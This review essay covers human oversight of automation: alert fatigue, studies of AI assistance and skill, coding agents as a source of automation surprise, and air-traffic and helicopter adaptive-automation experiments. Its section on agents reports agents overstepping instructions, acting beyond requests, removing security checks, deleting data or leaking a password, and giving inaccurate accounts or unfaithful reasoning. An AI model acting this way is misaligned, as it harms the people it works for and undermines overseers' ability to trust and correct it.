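Security analysts already had too many alerts to check before AI agents arrived. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent false alarms. The figures come from Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection products, so they warrant some caution. Still, at one minute per alert, checking 4,484 would take about 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. Analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and stop looking at them.

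An agent that investigates each alert should help, but someone has to read the reasoning it writes out. Most systems select what to show the analyst based on how risky the alert is or how unsure the AI is. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the analyst's attention as constant. They propose a system for submarines that also estimates how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it has changed course. When the crew is busy, the AI would resolve more of the minor alerts by itself and, for a serious alert, show the sailor only the most doubtful step in its reasoning.

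Conklin and colleagues recognise an obvious danger in their design, which would hide the most alerts from people when an intrusion could do the most harm. They therefore keep a separate estimate of the risk of attack, which would make the system show more alerts when outside connections are open. They would also store every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly make the sailor review some cases in full, to discourage blind acceptance. No operator has tried any of this. Conklin and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis, not a result, that the vessel's data can predict how well someone reviews alerts. The paper states the workload problem clearly but provides no new measurements of it.

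Analysts may delegate less to AI than such designs assume. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study of analysts using language models in a working security centre. The analysts mostly used the models to understand alerts and gather background, and seldom to make the final decision.

### Learning to program with AI

Checking an agent's code takes much the same skill as finding faults in one's own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial to test whether people acquire that skill when AI helps them. Its researchers gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two programming tasks that required a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the answer on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

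The engineers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The engineers without AI made more errors during the task, and working through them was probably how they learned.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

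| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

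The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Asking good questions may not be what prevented the harm, because nobody assigned people to these habits, and those who wanted to understand the library would probably have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. The overall gap between people with and without AI is a firmer result, and Anthropic, which sells programming AI, had no commercial reason to want it.

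AI help can also affect what people do immediately after it stops. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

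| Experiment | Solved: worked alone | Solved: after AI | Skipped: worked alone | Skipped: after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment overstates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had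 worked alone.

Ten minutes with a chatbot is too short for an adult to forget how to do fractions, so, as with the Polish endoscopists, a change in effort is more likely than a lost ability. Part of the gap may also be due to the comparison group having just practised. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost nothing by skipping. A developer whose agent stops working has better reasons to persist. The researchers did not test anyone hours or days later, so the effect may pass quickly.

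Longer-term evidence on programmers is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not prevent AI use, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing their practice improved more slowly. The pattern did not appear among those who had qualified for the leading student contests. One explanation is that contests which ban AI select people who use it to learn more rather than to practise less. But the study infers how people used AI from their records, and it cannot rule out that slow learners turned to AI because they were struggling.

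*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap in the evidence is hard to fill. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover vast numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The studies of programmers above mostly concern people still building their skills. It is a separate question whether a senior developer who has written little code for two years becomes worse at finding faults in it. That question is the closest to the one about airline pilots who no longer navigated by radio beacon.

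### Are agents surprising in the way autopilots are?

Woods and Sarter gave three conditions for automation surprise: the automation acts without a new command, the user doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback. The first condition fits agents even better than autopilots. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions for each task a user sets. An agent also chooses those actions itself, while an autopilot selects from a fixed list of modes. The complaint in Wu and colleagues' survey that agents change more than the developer requested is an example of this kind of surprise.

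Developers have gaps in their understanding of agents because an agent has no fixed list of modes to learn, whereas a pilot could in principle learn every mode of a 737's autopilot. An agent may respond differently to the same request on two occasions, and its maker may replace the underlying model while the developer is still getting used to the old one.

The case for more feedback applies least well to AI agents. An agent produces a running account of its work, often far more than anyone can read, so the developer misses the important line. The result can be the same as in Palmer's cockpit, where the pilot overlooked one small label, but the remedy is nearly the opposite, because adding information would make the problem worse. Part of what the developer sees is also the agent's own description of what it did, which may be wrong. Only 20 per cent of the developers in the survey kept or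 inspected a separate log of the agent's actions.

During 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended. In some of them, an agent treated a routine instruction as permission for something much broader. These cases meet the first two conditions because the agent acted without a further command and the people in charge misunderstood what their instruction allowed. Like air accident reports, these reports do not show how often things go as planned.

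Surprises can also take longer to notice in software work than in flying. The pilots in the earlier studies usually noticed quickly, because the aircraft climbed or failed to descend. A developer may discover months later that an agent removed a security check. But developers often have time to stop the agent, think and restore the previous version, while a pilot near the ground does not. That time doesn't help if the agent has already deleted data or sent a password to someone else.

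### Does AI make the old ironies worse?

Mica Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI adds new problems to those Bainbridge described. People cope with an imperfect machine by learning its weak points and working around them. That knowledge becomes less reliable when the system learns or changes, and the better the system performs, the fewer chances people get to see it fail. Its limits and biases are hard to detect from outside, so they can affect the operator's own decisions. Fluent language makes them even harder to detect, because people tend to take a confident, well-phrased answer as a sign of competence.

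Her article argues from earlier research and was written before programming agents were common, but much of it still describes them well. A developer cannot tell from the style of an agent's report whether parts are missing.

One counterargument is that a developer can ask an agent why it changed a file, whereas a pilot who wonders why the aircraft has levelled off must search through pages of settings. A good answer would immediately clear up the developer's confusion. However, Conklin and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning did not match the process that produced its answer. In other fields, explanations have also failed to stop people from following wrong advice. An agent's answer can therefore help a developer decide what to investigate, but it can't replace checking the work.

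Testing is a stronger reply to Endsley, because it does not require people to understand or believe the agent. If a program must charge the right tax on 500 sample orders, a computer can try all 500 in seconds and repeat the test after every change. The plant operators Bainbridge described could not test a computer's decision this way before it took effect. Good tests remove some of the checking work that grows as agents write more.

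Developers make less use of automated checks than they could. Only 38 per cent of those in the survey relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 12 per cent on a second AI tool. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought to test. If the agent misunderstands the tax rule and writes both the program and the tests, both will contain the same mistake and every test will pass. A test of the finished program also doesn't show which files the agent read while writing it.

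Endsley's argument is therefore weakest for well-defined code that people can test independently, and strongest for unclear goals and actions with effects outside the program. Developers seem to see this difference. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more freedom, many wanted greater reliability, but in more than half of the answers they wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo.

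## Air traffic control and helicopters: designs meant to reduce workload and surprise

Aviation researchers have long tested ways to make automation easier to supervise. They have matched advice to air traffic controllers' own way of working, shown operators more of a machine's reasoning, and built automation that takes over tasks only while the operator is overloaded.

### Advice that matches the controller's own methods

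When two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other (a conflict), an air traffic controller can usually solve the problem in several ways, by turning either aircraft or changing its speed or height. Software can search for the most efficient solution, but *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the results often look erratic or robotic to controllers, who expect tidy headings and standard traffic flows. Such solutions are also harder to put into standard radio phrases. A controller who sees an odd solution has to spend time deciding whether it is a good idea or a mistake.

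Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn thought that controllers would accept advice more readily if it resembled their own solutions. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) reports their test with 16 professional controllers, and Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) describes how it worked. Each controller first solved a series of simulated conflicts, one of which came up four times without the controller knowing. The researchers then replayed either the controller's own solution to that conflict or a colleague's different but safe one. The controllers believed that both came from software.

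Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them in 25 per cent of cases.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find out why controllers accept or reject automation. One possible reason was that people do not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Each controller solved one conflict four times. Seven steered one aircraft behind the other at least three times, four steered it in front at least three times, and three did each twice. Their solutions varied more in the details, and only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

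Controllers' stated preferences also differed from what they did. Seven consistently made aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, but when the researchers asked how they preferred to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution and four chose the reverse. A system that learned from stated preferences would therefore have given some controllers the wrong advice.

Another possibility was that controllers disliked machine advice. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some solutions came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 solutions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources, and some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. They rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and closer to their own, although the two sets were identical.

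The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched their own methods (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7 per cent). *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), a later paper on the trainees, reports that the difference was not significant.

### A larger test with machine learning

Westin, Borst and colleagues tested three kinds of advice in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts, and four to six weeks later the controllers received advice on two of them. Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice followed the solutions of many controllers, and optimised advice ignored their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little detour.

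Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers built the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. The table shows which kind of advice the controllers agreed with most.

| Where and which conflict | Advice with the highest agreement | Did workload differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | No |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | Yes: it rose as advice became less personal |
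| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised | No |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | No |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own method than the advice built from their own solutions. In the second conflict, the workload difference was barely significant (*p* = .044), and no two kinds of advice differed significantly from each other.

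Westin and colleagues conclude that personalised advice makes an AI system more acceptable. Their Swedish results partly support this, but the results for the first Italian conflict go against it. The distance between the aircraft may better explain the whole pattern. The optimised advice aimed to leave about 7 nautical miles between them in Italy and 10 to 11 in Sweden, and controllers who preferred a similar distance generally responded to it more favourably. If distance matters most, a controller could set a preferred distance and leave the rest to the software, which would be much easier than training a model for each person.

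Acceptance is also a poor measure of safety. In an experiment Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published in 2005, a conflict-detection aid improved experienced controllers' performance and lowered their workload while it was reliable. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were worse at detecting it than they were without the aid. In the study of 14 Swedish controllers, the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, so the study could not show whether familiar-looking advice makes people check less.

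Advice that matches a controller's own way of working should reduce surprise, since controllers see a solution they might have chosen, and it may save some checking. But a system that copies a controller will also copy the controller's mistakes, and the controller is unlikely to question them. Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable they are. Personal methods could also make work harder for colleagues, because a controller who takes over a sector needs to understand what the previous one was doing.

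None of these experiments tested whether matching advice preserves or erodes skill. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system could start with advice close to the controller's own methods and gradually introduce better solutions as trust grows, so that it acts partly as a trainer. This might widen the controller's repertoire. But the controller would have come to trust the system because its early advice was easy to agree with, which is weak evidence that its less familiar advice is right.

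### Showing what the machine is doing and why

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system "peculiar" if it does strange things for reasons the operator can understand, and "confusing" if it does the right thing for no visible reason. Transparency means showing the operator what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next, which addresses the weak feedback that Woods and Sarter identified as a condition for surprise.

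The controllers in these experiments used a display called the Solution Space Diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram draws a ring around it and marks the headings that would bring it too close to another aircraft. In the Swedish study, the trainees used two versions. One showed the dangerous headings only for the aircraft's current speed, so the trainee had to scroll through other speeds and remember the results. The other showed the dangerous headings for every speed at once.

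The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered, but they also thought it lowered their workload and made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. They accepted the same share of advice with both versions. The fuller version explained the traffic better, but not why the software had chosen one safe solution over another.

The later study in Italy and Sweden tested a display that came closer to explaining the software's choice. At the lowest level of transparency, controllers saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added the diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included the software's target distance. Transparency had no significant overall effect on workload, agreement or understanding. Where there was a trend, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information.

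Westin and colleagues explain this convincingly. A controller who sees only a heading may accept it, but one who can read that the software is set to keep 10 miles of separation, and who would have left 7, has a reason to change it. Transparency should make people more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice, so a fall in acceptance does not mean that it has failed. Studies should include some wrong advice and measure whether people with more information catch more of the errors.

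In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out that most systems make a recommendation and then give reasons for it. The user has to start from the machine's answer and reason backwards, which can introduce bias. They describe an alternative in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. The operator still has to choose, which may preserve skill better than an explanation of a choice already made. The paper is conceptual and does not test this.

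Explanations also take time to read, so transparency could raise workload while it reduces surprise. But a 2024 systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that, in experiments where people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. The effects varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

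### Automation that takes over when the operator is busy

Advice and explanations don't reduce the number of tasks an overloaded operator has. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes three types of automation by how the division of work between pilot and machine changes. Static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, keeps the same division until the pilot switches something on or off. Adaptable automation lets the pilot adjust how much the machine does, but this is one more job for a busy pilot. Adaptive automation changes the division automatically, according to how heavy the pilot's workload seems to be.

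It works as a loop:

1. **Measure.** Sensors record signs of effort, such as heart activity, pupil size or brain waves, or software tracks how many tasks are under way.
2. **Estimate.** A model turns these data into a workload score.
3. **Compare.** The system checks the score against an upper and a lower limit.
4. **Choose.** Above the upper limit, it picks the task whose removal should help most. Below the lower limit, it picks a task to give back.
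5. **Hand over.** It moves the task at once or asks the operator to agree.
6. **Repeat.** It measures again to see whether the score is back between the limits.

The limits have to be far enough apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes over a task when the score passes 60 and returns it when the score falls below 50, and that the task adds 20 points. At a score of 61 the system takes the task, and the score drops to 41. That is below the lower limit, so the system gives the task back, the score returns to 61 and the cycle starts again. With a lower limit of 30, the system would keep the task until the work became easier. In general, if *R* is the upper limit, *G* the lower limit and *w* the workload of the task, a stable system needs

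*R* − *G* > *w*

Even then, the score may be wrong, because the body's signals don't reliably indicate mental effort and differ from person to person. A system could take a task from a pilot who is excited but coping well, or return one to a pilot who is quietly planning a difficult landing.

### How a hand-over can cause a surprise

Suppose a helicopter pilot is balancing fuel between two tanks when several radio calls come in. The system detects that the pilot is overloaded and takes over the balancing. A minute later the radio goes quiet and the system hands the task back. If the pilot noticed the first change but missed the second, nobody is managing the fuel, and the pilot may not find out until a tank runs low.

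Adaptive automation that takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for automation surprise. It acts without a command, the pilot does not know exactly what triggers it, and the only sign of the change may be a small light. An overloaded pilot is also least likely to notice that change. Adaptive automation can therefore cause the kind of mode confusion that airline pilots have experienced, even when it works as designed.

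Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals and ample warning before a hand-over. The system could also ask for the pilot's consent, but this gives an overloaded pilot another decision to make and fails if the pilot is unconscious or too busy to answer.

### The US Army's experiment

A Black Hawk helicopter made its first fully autonomous flight in 2022, and US Army pilots increasingly supervise such systems. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested consent and transparency together in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four Army aviators, with about 2,600 flying hours on average, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: turning off warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing the fuel in two tanks.

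The researchers used a computer model to calculate in advance how demanding each of 192 combinations of tasks would be. The system used those scores, which avoided the problem of reading workload from the body. The experiment therefore tests the hand-over but not the measurement of workload. The automation succeeded at each task about 80 to 85 per cent of the time, roughly as well as a novice.

Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. With forced hand-overs, the system took and returned tasks by itself, and the aviator could not overrule it. With voluntary hand-overs, a switch changed colour to suggest a hand-over, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In two of the conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a change. The researchers also froze the simulation at intervals to ask the aviators about the situation.

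| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Knowing current readings (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
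| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

#### Consent helped people keep track

Voluntary hand-overs clearly improved the aviators' understanding scores. One question behind this score was which tasks the system had automated during the previous round, which would be easier to answer for people who had flipped the switches themselves. The score may be a poor measure of how well they understood everything else. The result is still useful, because hand-overs cause surprises when people lose track of who is doing what. The aviators also handled radio calls better with voluntary hand-overs, though they were somewhat worse at knowing current readings.

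Consent did not significantly change workload, so the extra decisions seem to have added little work. The experiment cannot show whether adaptive automation itself lowers workload, because every condition included it.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that consent led to better-judged trust, because aviators looked less at automated tasks when they had consented to the hand-over. With the panel on, for example, the automated fuel task took up 14 per cent of their gaze under voluntary hand-overs and 33 per cent under forced ones. Looking away does suggest trust, though Parasuraman and Manzey might have called it complacency. It is less clear that the trust was justified, since the automation got about a fifth of its work wrong.

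#### Did the panel raise workload?

The averages reported by Vogl and colleagues do not support their main conclusion about transparency, that the panel raised workload. NASA-TLX ratings were almost the same with and without the panel (*p* = .765), and the aviators multitasked more efficiently and did better at putting out the warning lights when they could see the panel. Vogl and colleagues still advise designers to hide information like the panel's during demanding phases of flight.

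The conclusion comes from a statistical method that merges ten workload measures into combined scores. The researchers had reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant more workload, and the method can also reverse the direction of its combined scores. Confusing the two directions may explain the mismatch.

The findings on awareness have a similar problem. The study describes pilots as better at predicting events without the panel, but on the averages in its table they did much better with it. Only their understanding was better without the panel, mostly when hand-overs were forced. If the table is right, the panel helped pilots anticipate the system, as transparency should, without clearly adding to their workload. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the study is not a good reason to hide information from pilots.

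Its advice on hand-overs has firmer support. The researchers recommend that the system ask for the pilot's consent by default and force a hand-over only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. When it does, it should give a clear reason and let the pilot take back control quickly.

### What other studies of adaptive automation found

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the adaptive system did better.

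| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

The reduction in workload is the largest effect, and nearly all the studies that measured workload found one. However, these figures deserve caution. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and its bibliography has only 22 entries, so readers cannot check the calculations. It also omits the promised statistics on how much the results varied. Some of the systems let users make the changes themselves, so the averages are not limited to automation that adapts on its own.

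The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the system. Johnson found the largest benefits when systems responded to the operator's state, smaller ones when they responded to events such as a fault, and the smallest and least consistent ones when they stepped in because performance dropped. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that the paper cites, systems triggered by performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. An operator who expects to lose a task after one mistake has an extra worry, and may have been about to correct the mistake anyway.

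There is little evidence about effects on skill. None of the 35 studies measured skill over the long term, and only two tested people's manual performance after they had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse performance after adaptive automation.

Adaptive automation could in principle protect operators' skills by giving tasks back to them in quiet periods, but they would then practise each task mainly when it was easy, because the machine would take over when the work became hard. A pilot might stay good at managing fuel on a calm flight but get almost no practice managing it in an emergency.
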